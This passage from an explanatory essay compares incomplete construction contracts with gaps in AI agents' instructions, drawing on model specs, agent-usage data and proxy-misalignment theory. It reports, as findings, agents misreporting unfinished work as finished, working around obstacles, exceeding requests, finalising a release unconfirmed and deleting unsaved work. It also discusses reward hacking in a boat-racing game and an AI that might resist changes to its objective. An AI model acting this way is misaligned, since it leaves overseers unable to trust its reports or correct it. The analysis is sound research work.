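Kim and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since knowing the expected behaviour was what helped their agents fix bugs. The coding agent that worked with CLARITI was a mid-sized open model limited to 30 steps, so it may have been worse at finding errors on its own. As agents improve, they should need to ask less about what the program does and relatively more about what the user wants.

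All three methods used small models and had simulated users answer the questions. In CIGAsk and CLARITI, the simulated user could see the complete version of the request. Real users may answer carelessly, change their minds or become unavailable, and an agent trained only on perfect answers may expect too much of them.

### What developers ask for and what deployed agents do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules on unclear instructions, but their main guidance on asking questions leaves the threshold to the model's judgment. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It also told them to take extra care with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In effect, this lowers the threshold for asking where *L* is large.

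The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec treats stating assumptions and asking questions as a "guideline", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are OpenAI's weakest kind of instruction, and context can override them without anyone saying so. A user who writes "I'm about to board a flight, please have this done when I land" has probably overridden the guideline for minor questions, but presumably not for whether to delete the company's records.

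OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what the user wants. A model that remembers which quarters the user chose last month doesn't need to ask again, but it may use the wrong ones without detecting the error if the company has since changed its calendar.

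Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the two texts and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases. This matters for clarifying questions because a model should obviously ask before wiping a disk, but the decision is harder when a request is probably clear and a mistake would be moderately serious.

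Anthropic's constitution directs Claude to ask when an ambiguity is genuine, while OpenAI's 2025 wording puts more weight on whether an action depends on an assumption. The two would usually lead to the same behaviour but can differ at the extremes. If a user asks for "a photo of a dog" for a draft slide, the breed is open but hardly worth a question. An agent told to "delete the old backups" may need to ask even if the request sounds clear. The rule for asking supports OpenAI's emphasis in both cases, although a model that applies Anthropic's guidance sensibly would probably do the same thing.

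Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software vendor Cosmic. A turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user, so these rates aren't comparable with the shares of sessions or runs in the experiments.

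Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Nobody checked how often Claude should have asked, so the data only show when it did.

The reasons for stopping, which Claude itself classified, give some idea of what was missing:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
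|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
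| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify vague requests, though when Claude offers a choice of approaches, it is often asking what the user wants. The most common reason users interrupted Claude, at 32%, covers both supplying something Claude hadn't asked for and correcting ordinary mistakes. Some of these interruptions must reflect gaps that Claude didn't notice. Users rarely interrupted because they had changed their minds, and changes of mind were also rare in *SWE-chat*.

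Experienced users seemed to prefer correcting Claude over approving each step. New users let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9% over a similar range of experience. Correcting Claude is a reasonable way to handle gaps in much coding work, because a wrong guess is usually easy to undo. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions to be irreversible in a separate sample from agents that other companies had built on Claude.

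Asking is only one part of stopping when necessary. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had often worked around obstacles instead of stopping.

Users can make agents check with them much more often by asking them to. On the action tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked a question in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review the work first, and in 16% when the user told them to act. Most of the questions in the first group were requests for confirmation. These can still catch gaps the agent missed. A user who reviews an email before it is sent may see that it is addressed to the wrong Sarah, even if the agent never noticed there were two.

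## Why contracts and AI objectives are left incomplete

An agent would ask fewer questions and make fewer wrong guesses if the user wrote out every requirement, but the writing takes time, and much of the detail might never matter. Building owners face the same choice when they decide how much detail to pay for in their drawings. Two of the three economists who produced the California estimates had already developed a theory of how complete a design an owner should buy.

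### How much design to pay for

Pencils are easy to specify, as Bajari and colleagues point out, but a buyer often spends a lot turning its needs into specifications for something custom-made. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models a buyer who has to pay for a comprehensive design and also chooses how to pay the builder.

Under a fixed-price contract, the builder keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to cut costs. But each change reopens the price, which brings haggling and disruption. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer repays the builder's costs and adds a fee. The builder has little reason to economise, but changes are easier because the buyer pays for the work they require. Bajari and Tadelis show that cost-plus contracts are better for more complex projects.

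A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Let *m* be the number of changes that a design leaves for later, and suppose that halving *m* doubles the cost of the design. The design then costs *K*/*m*, where *K* is larger for a more complex building. If each change has an adaptation cost of *a*, the buyer pays

*K*/*m* + *am*.

This is lowest when *m* = √(*K*/*a*). At that point, another dollar spent on design would save exactly a dollar on changes.

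Suppose a warehouse and a laboratory cost the same to build, but *K* is $40,000 for the warehouse and $1 million for the laboratory. Adapting to a change costs $10,000 under a fixed price and $2,500 under cost-plus, but a cost-plus builder spends $50,000 more than a thriftier one would. These numbers are invented.

| | Warehouse, fixed price | Warehouse, cost-plus | Laboratory, fixed price | Laboratory, cost-plus |
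|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes left for later | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Design | $20,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Adaptation | $20,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Lost thrift | $0 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | $70,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |

The warehouse is cheaper to build with a fixed price and a nearly complete design, while the laboratory is cheaper with a cost-plus contract and a design that leaves 20 changes for later. The laboratory's owner could reduce those to two, but the design alone would then cost $500,000. A laboratory with 20 change orders may therefore have had the right amount of design.

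In an earlier draft, Bajari and Tadelis (1999) extended the argument to whether a buyer should hire another firm at all. They concluded that in-house production is better for more complex products. An owner with its own crew can change the plan without renegotiating a contract.

### What the buyer has to know

Facts about private construction inspired Bajari and Tadelis's model, so the fact that it explains them is not independent evidence for it. Evidence from large projects doesn't settle the matter either. Makovšek and Bridge, who compared ways of procuring these projects, consider the effects of strong incentives on them unclear. They warn that the industry's beliefs may be wrong where evidence is missing.

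A more basic difficulty is that the buyer has to know how complex the project is. Suppose the laboratory's owner thinks the building is as simple as the warehouse and buys $20,000 of design at a fixed price. The project will then need 50 changes instead of two, and the total will be $520,000. The theory explains why a sensible owner leaves some gaps on purpose, but much of the trouble in the construction records may come from owners who didn't know how many gaps they were leaving.

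Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, ask how far people should refine what they want before handing software work to agents. Their example is an ordering system that marks an order "cancelled" both when the customer cancels it and when the payment times out. The company wants a separate "expired" status for timeouts. Agents can quickly add the new status throughout the code, but somebody still has to decide what happens if a payment arrives after the timeout.

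Wang and Liu argue that agents have made execution easy, while human judgment and checking remain scarce. Easier execution means code can be redone with less effort after a change, which favours specifying less in advance. It does much less to limit the damage when a team discovers, a month later, that the system has been keeping payments for expired orders. Wang and Liu propose refining the specification gradually, but they call this a hypothesis that still needs testing.

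### Reasons for leaving things out

In reinforcement learning, designers tell an AI system what they want through a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward function to a contract. A complete contract would set out what an agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world, and people almost never write one. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

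Reward functions have gaps too. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. The system learned to drive in circles, hitting the targets that earned points, and never finished the race.

The table adapts Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's list of reasons for incompleteness, with construction examples added.

| Reason | In a contract | In a reward function |
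|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of it | The owner doesn't know about an old foundation | The designer doesn't foresee a side effect |
| Thinking and drafting cost too much | The designer doesn't draw every screw | Further engineering doesn't seem worth the cost |
| Nobody can describe or verify it | No court could measure whether a lobby is "welcoming" | No known training method can teach the goal |
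| The parties plan to revise it | The owner sets an allowance and picks the carpet later | The designer plans to adjust the rewards later |
| A third party will decide | A court or arbitrator settles the matter when it arises | Somebody else supplies the missing judgment later |
| Strategy | A bidder keeps quiet about an omission | The designer withholds information to improve the training |

Gaps left for the last three reasons, or to save on drafting, are deliberate. Postponing a choice can be better even if drafting costs nothing, because the parties will know more later. An owner may choose a better carpet after seeing the finished room than from a catalogue two years earlier.

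Strategic reasons for leaving contracts incomplete apply less easily to AI, because designers don't bargain with a machine over its rewards. But designers do sometimes withhold information to get better results. When a system learns from simulated objects before handling real ones, hiding the features that mark an object as simulated can help the system apply what it learned to the real ones.

Adding a term can even make a contract worse. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to spend time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Mechanics who are paid for each completed repair have a reason to recommend repairs the car doesn't need. Economists have shown that when some of the work is hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the reward for the part that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving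 cars, where a strong reward for speed could overwhelm a weak and unreliable one for cooperating with other drivers.

They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable. On this view, designers should plan for gaps instead of treating each one as an engineering error.

### The vase in the way

Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on the boxes it moves. Later, somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function gives the vase no value.

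A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase. Law and custom add implied terms to human contracts, and a worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that these outside rules make it reasonable for people to sign incomplete contracts, because each side can predict roughly how the community would fill a gap.

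A fixed list of such rules wouldn't be enough for the robot. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, people may not care about the vase, but they may care a great deal if the patients believe it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose that AI systems learn to predict which actions a community would condemn in a given situation, and count that condemnation against those actions.

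One objection to comparing AI objectives with contracts is that the people in a contract have their own interests, whereas a designer gives an AI system its goal, so in principle the system's goal should match the designer's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this objection themselves and reply that a conflict arises as soon as the stated reward differs from what the designer really wants, because the system can then score well on that reward while leaving the designer worse off.

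Incomplete contracts and incomplete AI objectives pose similar problems but may need different remedies. A contractor who ignores an implied term can lose money in court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such outside penalties are hard to apply to an AI system, and suggest building something like guilt into the system instead.

Another remedy from economics is to "sell the firm" to the agent, who then keeps all the profits and bears all the losses. A fixed-price contract does this in part, because the builder keeps any savings. Doing the same for an AI system would mean specifying the human's full set of values, which nobody can do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version, such as rewarding a photo-tagging system for the wider success of the social network as well as for its tags. This gives the system more information but also adds proxies.

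They also suggest that a powerful system's willingness to ask for human input might reveal how well its goals match ours, since a badly aligned system loses more when a human overrules it. Counting its questions wouldn't be enough, because the system could ask only about choices where it already agreed with the human.

The vase example has become weaker since 2018 because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and a current one would probably recognise that people don't want their vases broken. Private rules are harder to infer. An agent can use common sense to recognise that credentials are sensitive, but not to tell that an innocently named file contains some, as the validation packet did in *AM-Bench*'s meeting task.

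It is also unclear whose customs should fill a gap. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) also uses principal-agent economics, but treats alignment as a question of governance. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. A building contract names its parties, and a court can decide between them, but the company that trains an AI system, its users and bystanders may each expect different implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise that norms vary widely, but leave open whether AI will need its own legal institutions to settle such disagreements.

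### A hospital that forgets about cleaning

An incomplete objective does a lot of harm only under certain conditions, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human cares about several goods but gives the AI system a proxy objective that includes only some of them.

Suppose a hospital has 30 units of staff time to divide among surgery (*x*), emergency care (*y*) and cleaning (*z*). The true value of a division is

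*V* = ln *x* + ln *y* + ln *z*.

The logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit of a good worth less than the last. The hospital has never measured cleaning, so it tells an AI manager to maximise the proxy

*P* = ln *x* + ln *y*.

| Surgery | Emergency care | Cleaning | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 14.5 | 14.5 | 1 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 14.95 | 14.95 | 0.1 | 5.41 | 3.11 |
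| 14.9995 | 14.9995 | 0.001 | 5.42 | −1.49 |

The proxy rises at every step, so a manager who looked only at it would see steady progress. But the proxy can never exceed 5.42, its value when surgery and emergency care have 15 units each, whereas the true value can fall without limit. The last step raises the proxy by less than 0.01 and lowers the true value by 4.6.

The manager keeps taking staff time from cleaning because that time could raise the proxy, however slightly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every good the proxy omits ends up at its minimum.

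For the true value to fall without limit, further conditions have to hold. Let *s* be the list of amounts, *U*(*s*) their true value and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 the limit on resources. Both *U* and *C* are continuous and rise with every good, so more is always better but always uses something up. The main condition is that, for every level *u*, the set

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. In plain terms, anyone who keeps moving in one direction will eventually either run out of resources or push the true value below *u*.

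If this holds, and an omitted good can fall far enough, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level. The proxy only has to be continuous and rise with each good it includes. If the condition fails, an AI system could maximise at least one incomplete proxy without lowering the true value indefinitely.

The hospital fits the model if we score each good by its logarithm, so that the cleaning score falls without limit as cleaning drops from 10 units towards zero. No good can exceed 30 units, so no score can exceed ln 30, or about 3.4. Reaching a true value of *u* requires each score to be at least *u* − 2 ln 30. The scores that reach *u* therefore have both upper and lower limits, as the condition requires.

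### Changing the objective partway

One way to prevent the fall is to stop the manager from changing anything the proxy leaves out. If the hospital starts with 5 units of surgery, 15 of emergency care and 10 of cleaning, its true value is 6.62. With cleaning fixed at 10, the manager can still raise this to 6.91 by evening out the other two at 10 each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under this restriction a suitable proxy always rises and falls with the true value. But it is hard to hold constant many things that nobody has written down.

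Another way is to revise the objective, as a change order revises a contract. Suppose the director notices dirty wards when cleaning has fallen to 1 unit. At that point, an extra unit of cleaning is worth about 1, while an extra unit of surgery is worth about 0.07. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule, the director has the system trade off the two goods that matter most and least at the margin while holding the rest fixed, and then chooses the two goods again.

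| What the manager does | Surgery | Emergency care | Cleaning | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the original proxy | 14.5 | 14.5 | 1 | 5.35 |
| Balances surgery and cleaning | 7.75 | 14.5 | 7.75 | 6.77 |
| Balances surgery and emergency care | 11.125 | 11.125 | 7.75 | 6.87 |
| Balances surgery and cleaning again | 9.4375 | 11.125 | 9.4375 | 6.90 |

Without the first revision, the true value would have kept falling, to 3.11 and below. That revision recovers most of the hospital's loss in one step, and further revisions can bring the true value arbitrarily close to the maximum of 6.91. The hospital achieves this without ever writing a complete objective, since each one omits at least one of the three goods.

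The guarantee requires further assumptions about the shapes of *U* and *C*, which the hospital example meets. If the system can also change the omitted goods, the human has to check often enough that it can't do much damage between checks, and the system must not waste resources. If a system might destroy a great deal of cleaning for a tiny gain in surgery, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately. The system also has to accept the new objective. A builder can demand more money for a change, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield worry that a sufficiently strategic AI system might resist a change to its objective.

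The model also assumes that revising the plan uses up no resources. If the director noticed the problem only when cleaning had fallen to 0.1 units, balancing surgery and cleaning once would still bring the true value back from 3.11 to 6.74. If half of whatever was moved from surgery to cleaning were lost, the value could recover only to 6.06 at best. California's builders bid as if changes cost them more than they brought in, so a building owner who relies on revising the plan later could recover much less than the model suggests. The hospital example would have to include something like Bajari and Tadelis's adaptation costs before it could show how much to specify at the start.

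### How far value really falls

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 critique of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, Neth argues that their main condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm unless an omitted good can fall far enough. If the law required at least 1 unit of cleaning, the hospital's true value would stop falling at 5.35. If the hospital had also started with 2 units each of surgery and emergency care and 26 of cleaning, its true value would have been 4.64, and maximising the proxy would have raised it to 5.35.

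The condition is too strong because it rules out any measure of value that has a floor. Suppose the hospital's true value were the sum of the three square roots instead of the three logarithms. Taking everything from cleaning would then lower the true value by 18%, from 9.49 to 7.75, but it could go no lower. The unlimited fall in the hospital example therefore depends heavily on using the logarithm.

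Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration has a similar limitation. A content recommender serves four goods: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. They present this as a case that meets their conditions, but the limit on the squares keeps the sum from falling below −20.

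Neth proposes a milder condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted good is now above its minimum and any feasible arrangement that reduced it to its minimum would be worse than the present one. The hospital that starts with 10 units of everything meets this condition even if it must keep 1 unit of cleaning, because the best it could do with 1 unit is 5.35, below its current 6.91. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave the hospital worse off than it started, though the harm has a limit. This weaker result applies to many more situations, but it describes only the long run and can't be used to predict when the damage will start.

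Neth also doubts that revising the proxy is practical. To choose the right goods at each step, the director must know how much an extra unit of each is worth. People use proxies largely because they can't measure those values. If the hospital could measure the value of cleaning, it could have put cleaning in the objective from the start.

This objection is strong against the exact rule, but weaker against revision in general. The director can see that the wards are dirty without knowing that cleaning is worth 1 at the margin. Neth accepts a looser version, in which people stop the system when things seem to be getting worse, try to build a better proxy and start again. They still have to notice the problem in time and identify its cause, and the director may blame the flu if infections rise two months after the cleaners leave.

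#### When the proxy includes everything

Adding the missing good doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up Neth's point that a proxy can include every good but weigh them wrongly. Suppose the hospital adds cleaning to the objective but gives it a hundredth of the weight of the others. The manager will assign cleaning about 0.15 units, and the true value will be 3.50, hardly better than in the third row of the first hospital table.

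Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this result for arrangements in which increasing any good requires reducing another. If people would value at least one of these arrangements at or below some level, then some proxy that includes every good still leads to a result no better than that level. For example, a restaurant's AI manager whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

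They also consider testing a system's values before deployment. In a model where states of the world vary continuously, a test can require the system to agree closely with humans about almost every state. However strict the test, some set of values will pass it and still rank the worst possible state as the best, because the system only has to disagree with humans about a tiny region around that state.

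These results show that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the proxy in their proof as not particularly natural. To estimate the likelihood, they would need to know which values training tends to produce, which their model doesn't include. A designer who includes cleaning but gets its weight slightly wrong will still get a good result. If cleaning had half the weight of the others, it would get 6 units, and the true value would be 6.76.

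#### Limiting how hard the system tries

Cross and colleagues suggest designing systems that don't push any objective to its maximum. One such design, the quantilizer, chooses at random from a top share of the possible actions instead of always taking the best one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further, arguing that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper argues from the claim that some gap between the proxy and the intended goal is inevitable, but it also assumes that AI agents with many different goals would tend to seek similar means, such as resources and control. Someone who rejects that assumption could accept that proxies always have gaps without accepting that those gaps lead to a loss of control.

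A simple limit on the proxy score would help the hospital. Suppose the director asks for a score of 5.0 instead of the highest possible score, and the manager stops there, giving surgery and emergency care about 12.2 units of staff each and leaving 5.6 for cleaning. The true value is 6.73, only slightly below where it started, even though nobody has measured or mentioned cleaning. But if the director asks for 5.4, which looks much like 5.0 to someone who sees only the proxy, cleaning falls to 0.24 units and the true value to 3.98.

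## How far the construction evidence applies to AI agents

The hospital's director left cleaning out of an objective, and architects leave dimensions and power supplies out of drawings. To get from the building records to a conclusion about AI agents takes an argument with four premises:

1. Building documents are among the most careful instructions people write.
2. They still need changing on most jobs.
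3. Much of the change comes from things the writers did not or could not foresee.
4. The tasks people give AI agents are like building jobs in the ways that matter.

If the premises hold, agents' instructions will routinely have gaps, and results will depend heavily on how agents handle them. Each premise is at least partly wrong, but the argument still works with weaker versions.

### Rushed and unfinished drawings

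In *Impacts of Pre-Project Investment & Quality of Documents on Project Delivery Efficiencies*, Zhuang and Yuan (2021) asked Canadian subcontractors how complete the design documents were on their most recent project. The average answer was 66%, and only about 5% called the documents fully complete. Among the architects and engineers, 27% said they had too little time for the design.

The survey recorded opinions, which varied by profession. About 80% of contractors and subcontractors thought documents had got worse over ten years, while half of the architects thought they had improved. An alliance of design and construction associations commissioned the survey, which concluded that owners should invest more in planning and design.

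Some owners choose to leave documents unfinished. *Construction File*, from an industry association, lists four major causes of large claims, including calling for bids on incomplete drawings and trying to finish the design while reviewing the builder's shop drawings. Bajari and Tadelis showed that leaving some of the design for later can be sensible, but these owners seem to have left too much.

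A designer with more time and a larger fee would presumably have missed less, so the gaps in building documents don't show what even the most careful writer would miss.

The argument doesn't depend on that claim, only on building documents being more careful than the instructions people give agents. That is hard to doubt, since 88% of the coding requests that Kim and colleagues examined contained little more than a statement of the problem. The designers' reasons for leaving gaps also apply to people who use agents. Someone who types a one-sentence request is saving time, and usually has no colleague to check it. Even the Marquette Interchange drawings, which went through a quality review, had about 200 reported errors and omissions.

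### Jobs without changes

About a third of Indiana's highway contracts had no change orders, so "most jobs" is still correct, but only if changes of every kind are counted. The argument depends on how many contracts had a change because the documents fell short, and Indiana's published figures don't include that number.

The negative binomial model that fitted Indiana's counts allows a rough estimate. Suppose a share *p* of change orders are oversights, and that this share is the same on every contract. With the average of 4.5 change orders and a fitted value of 0.43 for the model's other number, the share of contracts with at least one oversight is

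1 − (0.43 / (0.43 + 4.5*p*))^0.43.

Oversights made up 29% to 53% of change orders, which implies that they affected 45% to 55% of contracts. If oversights are concentrated in badly drawn contracts, the true share of contracts affected is lower.

Pesek (2017), in *Impact of Construction Document Deficiencies on Heavy/Civil Low-Bid Infrastructure Projects*, found a much higher figure in a survey of 202 American contractors, owners and consultants who work on roads, bridges, sewers and similar projects. About 90% said someone had found at least one fault in the documents on their most recent project, and 82% said a fault had raised the cost. The survey included faults that never led to a change order, and it counted wrong quantities and designs that are hard to build as faults. People with complaints about drawings may also have been more likely to respond.

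The figure, whether nearer half or nine tenths, comes from jobs worth thousands or millions of dollars, while agents' tasks range from renaming a file to several days of programming. Larger highway contracts were much more likely to have many changes, so it is reasonable to expect gaps in the specifications for most long tasks but not for most short ones.

### New wishes and withheld faults

In Indiana, 71% of change orders were for something unforeseen or overlooked. Another 10% were scope changes, some of them because the owner simply wanted something new.

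Contractors' tactics make it harder to tell which faults they had foreseen. In Pesek's survey, 46% of contractors said it was most profitable to report faults in the documents after signing the contract. Another 31% said before signing, and the rest said the timing made no difference. Only 52% said they always or almost always reported faults during bidding, compared with 85% during construction. Some of that gap may be innocent, since a bidder has little time and may not win the job.

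When a bidder keeps quiet about a fault, the designer has still overlooked it, so the premise holds. But the date of a change order is poor evidence of when anyone first knew about the problem. An agent doesn't have the bidder's motive for keeping quiet, which is to win the contract and then charge for the change. If an agent doesn't mention a gap, it has probably missed it or expects its guess to be good enough.

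Whether the user overlooked something or could not have foreseen it matters more for agents. A user who forgot to say which quarters a report should use could have included them in a longer request, and can supply them as soon as the agent asks. But if an agent merging two customer lists finds 300 people with two different addresses, a longer request could not have settled which ones to use. The user may not have known about the conflicts and may need to investigate before answering.

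### Cheaper mistakes and faster answers

Builders and AI agents run into gaps in their instructions for much the same reasons, since both work from a text to produce what someone else has in mind. The differences between them mostly affect how much trouble a gap causes.

Software is easier to undo than construction work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 90.5% of these episodes, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in 11 episodes (0.07%) it did damage that was hard to reverse. In construction, Zhuang and Yuan cite research suggesting that an error that costs $100 to fix during planning could cost $10,000 to fix during construction.

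In one of the 11 hard-to-reverse cases, an agent finalised a software release without confirmation. In another, an agent deleted work the developer had not yet saved to the project's history. Five of the 11 cases affected systems outside the project, so how easily a mistake can be undone depends on where the agent is working. The tasks in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, for example, involve live systems, where acting on the wrong target can interrupt a service. The count of 11 is uncertain because the language model that rated the damage agreed with the human experts only 64% of the time.

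Damage was probably rare partly because people were watching. Only 1,504 episodes had a visible resolution, and the agent corrected itself without a complaint in 3% of those.

Answers also come faster from AI agents. The median response time for RFIs in Navigant's data was nearly ten days, whereas the median Claude Code turn in *SWE-chat* took about 20 seconds. When a wrong result appears that quickly, correcting it can take less time than preventing it. Many users seem to rely on correcting results afterward. Users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, while Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

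This way of working has drawbacks. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote in those sessions ended up in the versions that users saved. The speed also helps less when an agent works unattended, because it can build a lot on a wrong guess before anyone corrects it. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted 55 minutes or more.

Agents aren't paid for changes, so most of the haggling that Bajari and colleagues counted among California's adaptation costs disappears when an agent does the work. The disruption and rework remain.

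But payment also gives builders a reason to reveal gaps. A contractor who needs a circuit that isn't in the drawings will tell the owner, because it wants to be paid for it. An agent has no such reason. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may favour working code and finished tasks over following a developer's restrictions and reporting honestly, which are harder to measure. In 23% of the episodes, the agent misreported its work, often by saying that unfinished work was finished.

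Capable models may also work out what the user meant. *AURA* (2026) tested this with 100 queries designed to hide the user's real need behind a literal request. An agent that first inferred the user's intention scored 0.80 out of 1 for meeting that need, while one that took the queries literally scored 0.22. An agent without the separate inference step scored 0.73, so most of the improvement came from not being literal. An older, small model did the scoring.

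Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since removing most of the detail from coding tasks lowered success by only 6.4 percentage points. They didn't test the leading models, whose success rates might have fallen less. Among the models they did test, though, better models were not clearly better at filling in missing details. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest success rate with full descriptions, lost 15% of its successes when detail was removed, while MiniMax M3, which had the lowest, lost 12%.

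Inference also has a limit that has little to do with ability, as the experiments by Huang and colleagues showed. An agent can't work out that a manager has banned access to a file if nothing it can see mentions the ban.

The fourth premise is therefore too broad. Gaps arise in agents' tasks much as they do in building jobs, but a typical gap in a coding task costs far less if someone notices it and the agent hasn't affected anything outside the project.

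### Reason codes for coding agents

Tang and colleagues also recorded why each episode happened, which makes their study the closest counterpart to Indiana's reason codes. An episode could have more than one cause.

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent did not follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| The session did not reveal the cause | 26.9% |
| The instruction was vague, incomplete or inconsistent | 15.4% |
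| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.1% |
| The agent did more than the user requested | 9.5% |
| The agent lost track of something from earlier | 4.3% |
| The agent's usual practice overrode an explicit preference | 2.4% |

In one episode, the developer asked for "pagination" and wanted buttons for moving between pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled. Gaps in instructions like this one did contribute to some episodes, but agents failed to follow clear instructions more than twice as often. Even if every unexplained episode was due to a gap, gaps would have contributed to at most about 42% of the total.

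A builder who ignores a clear drawing normally has to redo the work at its own expense, and the owner signs no change order. Change-order data therefore leave out failures to follow clear instructions, which were the most common cause of the problems developers complained about with coding agents. Someone who knew only the construction figures would wrongly expect unclear instructions to be the main cause of those problems.

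The shares are approximate. Two researchers independently classified a sample and agreed on the cause 65% of the time. The language model that classified the full set matched their final answers 72% of the time.

Problems also clustered, as change orders did in Indiana. After a session with a problem, the next session on the same project had a 52% chance of another, compared with 34% after a session without one. If those rates are typical, about 41% of sessions have at least one problem. As in Indiana, the counts alone don't show why the problems clustered.

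### What the building records leave out

So far, most of the differences make gaps less serious for agents than for builders. Others suggest that the construction figures understate the problem.

The most obvious difference is the length of the instructions. In one software project described in *Codified Context* (2026), more than 80% of 2,801 human prompts were 100 words or shorter. The agents also received background material about the project, and specialised agents held knowledge about particular parts of it. Building this material took only 4.3% of the substantive prompts. A short request can work much like a note to an experienced builder when the agent has this background, but otherwise the agent must rely on the request and whatever it can find.

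Builders can also rely on trade custom and site visits. Language models have learned much general custom from human writing, and a coding agent can inspect existing code much as a contractor inspects a site. But neither helps with facts that nobody has written down. An office worker may know that the folder called "final" contains last year's version and that the finance director reads only the first page, but an agent usually has no way to find out.

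Change orders don't capture gaps that nobody notices, and neither do complaints in coding sessions. The users Tang and colleagues studied sometimes fixed an agent's work themselves without mentioning it, and the logs don't show those cases.

Security flaws are a likely example of gaps that users miss. *SWE-chat* used a scanner to check the code that users saved for possible vulnerabilities. The scanner found 0.47 new ones per 1,000 lines when agents had written nearly all the code, and 0.12 when people had written all of it. Someone who asks for a login page probably won't add that it should resist attack, and won't discover a security flaw by logging in. Agents may not have caused the whole difference, because the scanner can flag harmless code and people may use agents for different kinds of work from those they do themselves.

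Speed can also hide gaps in requirements. An essay published by O'Reilly argues that slow human work used to expose vague requirements, because reviewers noticed unusual cases and testers found situations nobody had described. An agent can now produce a plausible system before anyone has agreed what it should do. If that agent hands its work to another, the next agent treats any misunderstanding in it as fact. The essay offers no measurements, but its argument fits the early surge of RFIs in Wisconsin, when people were still reading the drawings to plan the work.

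### A compass for colleagues, railway tracks for AI

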